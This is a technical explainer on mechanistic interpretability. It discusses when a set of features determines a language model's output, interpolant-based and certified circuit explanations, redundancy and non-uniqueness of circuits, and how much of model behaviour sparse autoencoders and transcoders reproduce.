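A proof that no counterexample pair exists can also supply the rule that computes the output. In the three-number model with h3 = h1 and readings r1 and r2, if one copy answers yes, then 2.1r1 − r2 > 0, and if the other answers no, the inequality is false. This inequality contains only the readings, which the two copies share, so it is a Craig interpolant as well as the explicit rule for the output.

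If the features don't determine the answer everywhere, an interpolant can still describe a set of readings for which the answer is certain. Suppose that h3 can be anything between −1 and 1, and that r1 = 3 and r2 = 1. No state with these readings produces a no, because a no requires 2r1 − r2 to be at most 0.1, and here it is 5. Two valid interpolants are 2r1 − r2 ≥ 5 and 2r1 − r2 > 0.1. The second is much more useful because it covers every pair of readings that guarantees a yes.

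*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a network's inputs instead of probe readings. The method starts from one input, such as a patient whom the network classifies as at high risk of heart attack. The statement "the input is this patient" contradicts the statement "the network gives a different class", and a solver derives an interpolant from the contradiction. Every input that satisfies the interpolant is guaranteed to get the same class. These inputs form a region that can have sloping boundaries, so it can express a relationship between variables such as age and cholesterol, whereas older methods give a separate range for each variable.

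For the heart-attack network, which has 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, computing an interpolant took about 0.04 seconds and gave about 51 conditions. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, it took about ten seconds. One interpolation algorithm returned only the original input, which explained nothing, and another produced formulas averaging 67,000 conditions for the digits. Simplifying the heart-attack formulas as far as possible could reduce 51 conditions to about four, but took around 17 seconds per patient. On the larger networks, this simplification did not finish within the time limit.

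In later tests by Kolárik and colleagues, the method of Labbaf and colleagues never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers. Kolárik and colleagues extended it to 14 layers on image tasks, though some runs still timed out. Their main idea is to record which ReLUs are on or off for the chosen input, fix some or all of them in that state, and add this condition to the explanation. The explanation remains correct for the original network because it covers only inputs that leave those ReLUs in the same state.

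On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the region with every ReLU fixed always contained the one with none fixed, although fixing ReLUs might be expected to shrink the region. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the solver generalises better when it has fewer cases to consider. The resulting formulas can take up megabytes, so people need further tools to make sense of them.

They also tried a method that looks for conditions on each layer's activations that hold at the start, carry over from each layer to the next, and guarantee the class at the end. This is closer to a claim about internal features, but the prototype worked only on the small medical networks and timed out on every image task. An earlier proposal, *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020), typically gives explanations in terms of a hidden layer's activations. It uses statistical inference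 instead of logical inference, so its explanations are not proofs.

### Circuits with a guarantee

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a similar two-copy construction to certify circuits. The method joins the full model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and sets the components outside the circuit to zero in the circuit's copy. A program called a network verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around some given images. The keep-only tests described earlier compare a circuit with the full model only on a sample of inputs.

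The search for small circuits ran twice, once with sampled inputs and once with the verifier. The components were single neurons for the handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors, for the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
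| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but more than half of the circuits that passed on samples failed somewhere in the region. A circuit can therefore pass on sampled inputs and still fail on others very close to them. Each certificate, however, covers only a small region around particular images.

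A second guarantee is closer to determination. It keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the other components take any values they would have on some input in the region. To certify this, Hadad and colleagues give the two copies separate inputs, one for the circuit and one for everything else. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages met this standard in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and the method. Certification took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

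### States that no input produces

When the two-copy check covers a language model's late layers and allows all possible activations, a counterexample pair only has to satisfy the equations of those layers, so there may be no prompt that produces either state. In the three-number model, for example, no input produces (0.5, 1, 1) or (0.5, 1, −1) if h3 always equals h1.

We could add the early layers to the check, so that the solver would have to find two prompts instead of two activations. This would make the network larger, and prompts are awkward for a solver because each token is a choice from a long list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 ten-token prompts.

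Restricting the scope to states that prompts produce also causes the opposite problem, because even a random probe almost surely passes an exact check on them. The remedy, as before, is to search for pairs of states with nearly equal readings and clearly different outputs. For linear probes, this adds only a few linear inequalities, so the problem is hardly more difficult to solve.

The second guarantee for circuits avoids some unreachable states because components outside the circuit take the values they would have on a real input instead of zero. But combining those values with the circuit's values may still produce an unreachable state, as swapping activations between two prompts can. If h3 = h1 in all natural states, and (3, 1, 3) and (0.5, 1, 0.5) are both natural, then taking h1 and h2 from the first and h3 from the second gives (3, 1, 0.5), which is not natural.

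A more practical approach is to choose a scope that contains all the reachable states and is simple enough for the solver. If the proof succeeds over this scope, it also holds for the reachable states. In the three-number model, suppose h3 is always within 0.1 of h1. Two states with the same readings can then differ by at most 0.2 in h3, and so by at most 0.02 in score. A yes with a score above 0.02 therefore cannot share its readings with a no. If we also let the readings of h1 and h2 differ by up to 0.05 each, the scores can differ by at most 0.175.

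If the solver finds a pair of states that looks unnatural, the team can add a condition that excludes it and run the solver again. But each new condition needs its own justification. If the team only inferred it from recorded states, an unusual prompt may produce a state that violates it, and the proof wouldn't cover that prompt.

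## How small can a sufficient set be, and is there only one?

The whole activation always determines the output, so sufficient sets are easy to find if their size doesn't matter. A small set is much more useful, but a team that finds one can't assume it is the smallest or the only one. Networks often hold the same information in several places, and methods for finding small sets usually stop at the first one that works.

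### Two copies of one signal

A sufficient set is minimal if removing one or more of its members always makes it insufficient. Suppose a model refuses when feature a or feature b is on, and the two features always have the same value. Knowing either one is enough to predict whether the model refuses, so {a} and {b} are both minimal sufficient sets, and they have no member in common.

This depends on which states are in scope. If they include states where the copies differ, knowing that a is off is no longer enough to determine the answer, because b may be on. Only a and b together are then sufficient.

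For linear features, this kind of tie disappears when the scope is all possible activations. By the gradient condition from earlier, the smallest sufficient sets all span the same subspace as the output's gradients. Different features can still span that subspace. For the output h1² + h2², the features h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 work just as well as h1 and h2.

Adding a feature never stops a set from determining the output, so a team can remove features one at a time until removing any remaining feature would leave the output undetermined. The remaining set is then minimal. The keep-only test is different, because adding a component can spoil the output. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two yes-or-no inputs, x1 and x2, and combines six components by exclusive-or.

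| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 xor x2 |
| v6 | always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2. Keeping only v1 gives the right output. Keeping only v2 and v4 also works, because x1 xor (x1 xor x2) is x2. Neither v2 nor v4 works alone, so this pair is minimal, although it is twice the size of the smallest set. Keeping v1, v2 and v3 works too. Removing any one of them makes the output wrong, but removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which works. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at three components when one is enough.

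### Three criteria for a circuit in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found redundancy when they studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect which name appears twice, and others reduce the later heads' attention to that name. A group of "name mover" heads then copies the remaining name to the output.

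Wang and colleagues removed the name movers by replacing their activations with averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers. They suspected that this takeover came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

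A circuit without the backups could still match the model's normal output, so the paper used three criteria to judge a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the heads in X keep their normal activity. K is any set of heads we remove from the circuit, and C∖K is what remains.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
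- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for each head v in the circuit, there is some K without v such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

Suppose the model contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, and gives the right answer if either works. C1 alone is faithful but not complete. If we remove all of C1's heads, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still has C2. The two circuits together are complete. They also pass the minimality test, because every head in either circuit matters once we remove the other.

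These criteria therefore favour a set that includes both copies, whereas a minimal sufficient set includes only one. One copy is enough to predict what the model does in normal use, but we need to know about both to predict what happens when someone deletes a component.

The GPT-2 circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it, as mentioned earlier. Each head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's logit difference. Completeness could not be tested on every subset, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of related heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the most damaging subset found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

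Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backups. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the main circuit's, but random removals quickly showed that it was less complete. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have looked like the better account.

### The smallest set for one prediction

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how few components can reproduce a single prediction, where a component is one hidden unit of an MLP or one channel of an attention head. GPT-2 small has 46,080 components. His keep-only test sets every component outside the chosen set to zero, but only at the token where the model makes its prediction. The kept components are recomputed from what is left. A set passes if the model still gives the same top token.

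The search starts from the strongest contributors to the prediction. If they don't reproduce the token, it adds the components that supply their inputs. Once the set reproduces the token, the search removes any components that aren't needed. On a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small design, the median set had eight components. The table shows this model and six of the twelve models that other groups trained.

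| Model | Search finished | Median set size | Success of the same number of top contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's GPT-2 design | 115 of 150 | 8 | 7% |
| GPT-2 124M | 131 of 150 | 6 | 1% |
| OPT 125M | 141 of 150 | 16 | 7% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 134 of 150 | 2 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 60 of 150 | 6 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 47 of 60 | 2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 of 60 | 2 | 22% |

Random sets of the same size never reproduced the prediction in any model.

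These medians leave out three kinds of prediction. Oskin used only cases in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 30%, and confident predictions need fewer components. He also left out predictions that the model still made with every component at that token set to zero, which were 12% of the sample for his own model and 0% to 5% for the other twelve. The third kind is predictions for which the search ran out of steps. Across the twelve outside models, the search finished on 1,101 of 1,620 predictions, or 68%. The unfinished cases may need much larger sets, since in Oskin's own model the search had collected an average of 489 components in these cases without recovering the token.

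The sizes are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller sets. But they apply only to one token position. The model runs normally at earlier tokens, and the kept attention channels can bring in the results. Two components in a seven-billion-parameter model are therefore enough to finish a prediction but not to make it from scratch.

Random sets are also a weak comparison for sets found by a search. Qwen2.5 7B has 630,784 components, which make about 200 billion pairs. If one pair in a thousand reproduced a given token, there would be 200 million such pairs, but drawing one random pair for each of the 32 predictions would probably find none of them. The result shows only that a typical pair doesn't work, not that the pair the search found is special.

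Oskin found that the sets are not unique. When he started the search from random components instead of the strongest contributors, it succeeded about as often (85% of the time, compared with 89%) and gave sets of the same median size. The sets from the two searches had an average overlap of 0.31, measured as the number of shared members divided by the number of members in at least one of the sets. A fifth of the pairs had no members in common.

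Removal experiments in his own model also suggest redundancy. He typically had to remove the 13 strongest contributors to change a prediction that eight components could produce. Removing strong contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components partly compensated.

### One prediction and a whole behaviour

Determination is a condition on pairs of states, so it is uninformative for a single prediction. If the scope contains only one state, even an empty set of features determines the output, because there is no other state whose output could differ. Oskin's measurements show how much of the machinery at one token the model needs to produce a known answer, but they don't show that we could work out the answer from a few readings.

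A set that is sufficient for a behaviour, such as refusing or naming the right person, has to work for every prompt in the scope. Finding a small set for each prompt is much easier because the set can change with the prompt, but the choice of set may then carry information about the answer. Oskin's search uses the known token at every step, so someone who saw which components it kept might be able to guess the token without any readings. He has some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that each set writes one fixed token in every context. When he kept the same components in a different context, only 7% of the sets still produced the original token.

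The sets also change a great deal between prompts. In each model, 79% to 100% of the components that appeared in any set appeared in only one. Combining the sets from many prompts would therefore give a much larger set, which might not work because added components can spoil the output.

A behaviour with one name can also need more than one set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as different sentence structures. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Edge overlap, measured the same way as Oskin's, predicted this poorly, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither.

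Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that controlled changes to the inputs can make a search return circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. A team that finds two circuits for two kinds of prompt should therefore test each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that the model handles the two kinds differently.

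### Why the smallest set is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard these searches are for MLPs in the worst case. They defined a circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when the rest are removed.

Deciding whether some circuit of at most 20 neurons reproduces the output on one given input is NP-complete, like the verification problems in the previous section. If the circuit must work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every input.

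Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Counting the sufficient circuits is hard too, so a team can't easily find out how many alternatives it has missed.

A more modest goal is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it works and we know at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one, we can

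1. put the neurons in any order,
2. note that keeping all of them works and suppose that keeping none fails,
3. test the first half of the list, and
4. keep halving the gap between a length that works and a shorter one that fails.

When the two lengths differ by one, removing the last neuron in the longer list breaks the circuit. Finding this neuron takes about 16 tests with 46,080 components. But each of the other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary.

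Adolfi and colleagues think that common search methods, which remove components one at a time, mostly find circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. Their results concern the worst case. Trained networks could be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

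In very small networks, researchers can try every explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* did this for a network with two hidden layers of three units that had learned exclusive-or. It found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each as a set of logic gates that matched the activations.

The study also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The two candidates were "A or B, but not both" and "A and not B, or B and not A". Both passed the interchange test perfectly, in a total of 159 locations. The network can't be using all of these as its only method, but the tests gave no reason to prefer any of them.

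As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't solve the problem, because several could be equally simple, and an extra unit doesn't seem like a reason to call an interpretation false.

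These networks are tiny, and the same might not hold for language models. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* argues that anyone who makes this objection must explain why the problem would disappear with size. Evidence from larger models suggests that it doesn't. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families and found that sufficient sets need not be unique. In one of its studies, the verdict on the same neurons reversed depending on whether they were set to zero or given values from other inputs.

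*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a condition under which two circuits with little overlap both work. Roughly, if their contributions to each logit differ by at most δ, the gap between any two logits differs by at most 2δ from one circuit to the other. So if the right answer leads by more than 2δ with one circuit, it also leads with the other. The argument treats contributions as additive and the network as locally linear. A test based only on accuracy can't separate such a pair, though the argument doesn't prove that a given model contains one.

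Two different feature sets can both determine the same output, so a sufficiency claim can be true of each. This becomes a problem when a team also claims that its set is the one the model uses.

### Changes of coordinates that leave the output unchanged

Even if a model had no redundancy, its outputs would not determine a unique set of internal features. Suppose a model's final activation is (h1, h2), and its logits are 2h1 for yes and h2 for no. A second model stores k1 = h1 + h2 and k2 = h1 − h2 instead, and its logits are k1 + k2 for yes and (k1 − k2)/2 for no. The two models give identical outputs on every input, but the first coordinate of the final activation is h1 in the first model and h1 + h2 in the second.

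Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that the final-layer activations of two models can differ only by an invertible linear map if the models give the same logits on every input and meet three other conditions. The activations must have the same number of dimensions in both models, they must vary in every direction, and neither output matrix can have redundant columns.

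To prove this, let U and U′ be the output matrices and h and h′ the final activations for the same input, so that U′h′ = Uh. The columns of U′ are linearly independent, so U′ has a left inverse and h′ = Bh for a fixed matrix B. Then U′Bh = Uh for every h that occurs, and because these vary in every direction, U′B = U. If B lost any information, the columns of U would be linearly dependent, so B is invertible. If the output layer also adds a constant to each logit, the activations can differ by a fixed shift as well.

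An invertible matrix can turn any direction into any other, so the outputs don't determine which direction is the model's real feature. They also don't determine the angles between features, or whether a concept involves few or many entries of the activation. The change of coordinates doesn't affect whether a linear probe can read a property, because we can rewrite the probe in the new coordinates so that it gives every input the same score.

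Lee and Kondor treat two activations as equivalent under a set of probes if every probe in the set gives the same reading on both. Determination uses the same relation. Probes for h1 and h2 group states in the same way as probes for h1 + h2 and h1 − h2, so if one pair is sufficient, the other is too. A sufficiency test can therefore show which differences between states matter, but not how to divide them into named features.

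The theorem covers only the final layer. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so mixing the units would usually change the output. Lee and Kondor expect that middle layers may allow different changes of coordinates. Real models also don't have identical outputs, but an approximate match can still be useful. Lee and Kondor moved probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples from Mistral. The probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 93% of the time for toxic text, but only 67% of the time for jailbreaks. Guessing would give 50%.

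### Stating what a test leaves open

Joshi and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim should specify the quantity that the experiment estimates, the interventions it covers, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They illustrate the last with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so without testing them with a magnet, we can claim only that both are iron filings.

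For the GPT-2 circuit, such a claim would be that 26 heads recover a certain share of the average logit difference on sentences from 15 templates. The test replaces the other heads' activations with averages from sentences with three unrelated names, and leaves the MLPs alone. Other sets of heads might recover just as much. Calling these heads "the circuit for the task" is a stronger claim, because it rules out alternatives that nobody has tested.

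Joshi and colleagues also use "sufficient" in a different sense. In their example, a set of components is sufficient if changing it is enough to change the model's behaviour, whereas in a keep-only test it is sufficient if preserving it is enough to preserve the behaviour. A light switch is sufficient in the first sense because flipping it turns off the lamp, but not in the second, because the lamp also needs a bulb and a power supply. Researchers who report a sufficient set should say which sense they tested.

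How many of the equivalent feature sets a team needs to rule out depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so it doesn't matter which of these sets it reads. To steer a concept, a team needs to identify the group of directions that carries it, but not each direction within the group. To edit one piece of knowledge without disturbing others, the team needs to identify the individual features.

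## How much of a language model's behaviour do learned feature dictionaries reproduce?

Most of the feature sets discussed so far account for a single behaviour, such as choosing the right name, but a feature dictionary has to cover everything a model does. It is a list of thousands or millions of directions that researchers learn from a model's activations, aiming to approximate any activation with just a few of them. Dictionary features alone have so far reproduced only part of a language model's behaviour, and how much depends heavily on the measure. A dictionary for GPT-4 preserved 98% of the model's performance by one measure, but by another, using it reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

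### A few features plus an error term

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation in two steps. An encoder computes the features f from the activation h, and a decoder adds up one direction per feature to build an approximation ĥ:

f = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = c + f1d1 + f2d2 + … + fMdM

M is the number of features, d1 to dM are their directions, and training sets the numbers in W, b and c. Training brings ĥ as close as possible to h while the function σ sets most features to zero on each token. Some versions keep the number of active features low by penalising the size of the features. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest, and JumpReLU autoencoders drop every feature below a learned threshold.

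Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature in it responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The dictionary's approximation ĥ differs from the state h by an error term, e = h − ĥ. In the three-number model, a dictionary with features for h1 and h2 approximates the state (0.5, 1, 1) as (0.5, 1, 0), so the error term is (0, 0, 1).

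If a dictionary determines the output, it does so through the readings of all its features, including the zeros, so the feature set is not small even when few features are active per token. Which features are active also carries information. About 12 million features in the largest Sonnet dictionary were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The choice of 300 of them can hold about 5,000 bits, roughly as much as 300 tokens of text at 17 bits each. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that, with unlimited features, an autoencoder that uses only one per token can reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own feature. Such an autoencoder is a lookup table, and we learn nothing about the model from it.

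### Replacing whole computations

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's state at one point in the network from a few active features. A transcoder approximates a step of the computation, predicting an MLP's output from its input, also through a few active features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of the transcoders also have a direct linear map from input to output, so the features account only for the rest of the output.

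In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the model's running total at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used these to build replacement models, in which features do the work of the MLPs. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two kinds:

- A full replacement model uses the transcoder's prediction for every MLP output.
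- A local replacement model adds the prediction error back, so each MLP output keeps its original value.

Errors build up in the full version because the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement run each layer receives inputs that earlier errors have changed. The local version applies to one prompt at a time and fixes the attention patterns, which set how much information each token takes from the others, at their values from the original run.

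### Why adding the error back guarantees a match

The local replacement model gives exactly the original output on its prompt because its error term adds back whatever the features missed. A dictionary of random directions would match just as well, and so would a dictionary with no features, since its error term would contain everything that varies.

The states (0.5, 1, 1) and (0.5, 1, −1) have the same readings of h1 and h2, but their answers are yes and no. If we add the error terms back, we get both answers right. The features can't be responsible for the difference, because they are the same in both cases. The baseline in a keep-only test is the same for every prompt, whereas the error term changes with the prompt and carries information about it. To test whether the features are sufficient, we have to set the error term to zero or a constant, or take it from another prompt.

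The error term often matters in practice. Shi and colleagues describe circuits that Marks and colleagues built from dictionary features in the small model Pythia-70M. About 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But removing the error terms from the model's running total severely disrupted the model.

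In a safety-relevant example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. On the scrambled words, almost everything in the analysis was error terms, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

Holding attention patterns fixed leaves a similar gap. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The analysis shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that name, which is the interesting part of the computation.

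An exact match on one prompt is also weak evidence that the two models will respond alike to changes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the features in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

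### Five measures and one example

Researchers use at least five measures of how much a dictionary captures:

- *Variance explained* is 1 minus the average squared length of the error term, divided by the variance of the activations. It does not involve the model's output.
- *Loss recovered* compares the model's prediction loss in three cases: with its normal activation, with the reconstruction, and with the activation removed. It is the share of the damage from removal that the reconstruction avoids.
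- *Equivalent training compute* is how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss as the model running on the reconstruction.
- *Share of top answers matched* is how often the most likely next token stays the same.
- *Share of influence through error terms* is how much of the effect of the prompt on the output passes through error terms on its way. One minus this share is the replacement score.

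The second and third measures give very different results for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

To see how both can be true, suppose that the model's loss is 2 nats and that setting the activation to zero raises it to 12, about as bad as guessing at random among 160,000 tokens. (Gao and colleagues don't give the actual losses.) Recovering 98.2% of the 10-nat gap leaves a loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 is small next to 10, but late in training a model may need many times more compute to lower its loss by that much. Even a dictionary that raised the loss to 3, which would make the model much worse, would score 90%. If the baseline were instead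 the average activation, with a loss of 7, the dictionary with a loss of 2.18 would score 96.4%, although neither the dictionary nor the model's predictions had changed. Gao and colleagues prefer equivalent compute for this reason.

Ameisen and colleagues also report a completeness score, the share of each step's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, with more weight for important steps. For dictionaries of 10 million features on an 18-layer model, the two kinds of transcoder had almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores.

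| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |

Path length explains most of the gap because small losses at each step compound. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps. If each step keeps 78%, about 40% remains after 3.7 steps.

### The figures from 2024 to 2026

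The large dictionaries in the next table date from 2024 and 2025. Two later studies, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), used smaller dictionaries on open models, mainly to check what the measures mean.

| Source | Model and layer | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | at least 65% of variance explained |
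| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 98.2% of loss recovered; 10% of training compute |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | 18-layer model, all MLPs | 10 million | 50% of top answers matched; 39% of influence through error terms |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 73,728 | about 85% of variance explained |
| Delisle and Tan, 2026 | Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | 4 per entry of the activation | 99.96% of variance explained; 67% outside one direction |

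We can't read the rows as steady progress, because they use different measures, models and numbers of active features. The test behind the 50% figure is demanding because it replaces all the MLPs at once and covers only prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident. Outputs would probably match more often on easier tokens.

Researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers judged that the resulting analyses gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People also read only a pruned version of each analysis. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning kept 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, while milder pruning kept 236 nodes, with a completeness of 0.87.

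Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up a model's weights instead of its activations. They divided about 28 million of the 67 million parameters in a four-layer model into 38,912 simple pieces. On each input, the important pieces should be enough to produce the output even if an adversary removes any combination of the others, in whole or in part. This is closer to determination than any of the five measures, because the output must stay the same whatever happens to the other pieces. The method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, but it did not fully meet its own standard. Shi and colleagues report that a 320-step adversarial search still found removals of "unimportant" pieces that changed the output drastically.

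### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

To test whether dictionaries find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues trained them on data built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The dictionaries had the same size and the same number of active features. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions (with a cosine similarity above 0.8 counting as recovery). TopK, the exception, recovered 99.9%.

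It is unsurprising that wrong features can reconstruct well here, because 20 random directions capture a fifth of the variance in 100 dimensions, and an autoencoder can choose the best 20 from 3,200. When the team made some features much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all of the recovered directions belonged to the most common features.

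Researchers compared ordinary dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and other models with dictionaries whose encoder or decoder stayed fixed at its random initial values or could change only slightly from them.

| Measure | Ordinary dictionaries | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a named concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
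| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random, because some parts of the autoencoder were still trained in all of them. One version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, so up to 36% of its squared length could lie in a new, learned direction. Shi and colleagues add that the editing test is informative only at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, because ordinary and random dictionaries both scored about 0.5 at the other sites. In another test, using the sentences about Mary and John, a random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

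A dictionary can fail to recover the true features and still be sufficient, because different features can contain the same information. Korznikov and colleagues therefore give us more reason to doubt the names we attach to features than to doubt sufficiency. Variance explained, like recovery of the true features, does not measure sufficiency.

### One direction that hides the error

Many language models have a few enormous activation values, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan found that these values can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it reproduces everything else badly.

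In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 889/890 of the variance lies along the main direction. The dictionary reproduced this part almost perfectly but missed 33% of the rest. Because the rest is only about 1/890 of the total, the dictionary's reported explained variance is still 99.96%.

Loss recovered probably has a related flaw. Setting the activation to zero also deletes these huge values, which the model relies on to direct its attention. This damages the model so much that any dictionary that restores the main direction looks good by comparison.

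The same effect distorts which features look important. An autoencoder can build the main direction from one feature or from several whose other parts cancel out, and the combination differs between training runs. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature ranks as important. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another. A sufficient set made up of the top 50 would therefore consist mostly of features specific to one training run.

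Delisle and Tan subtract the main direction, train the dictionary on what is left, then add the direction back. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The models also lost up to 44% less performance when they ran on the reconstruction. The main direction adds only one feature to the set, so including it barely weakens a sufficiency claim.

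### Features that don't add up

If a model holds the same information in two features, removing both can change the output even though removing either one alone does not, so the separate effects don't predict the joint one.

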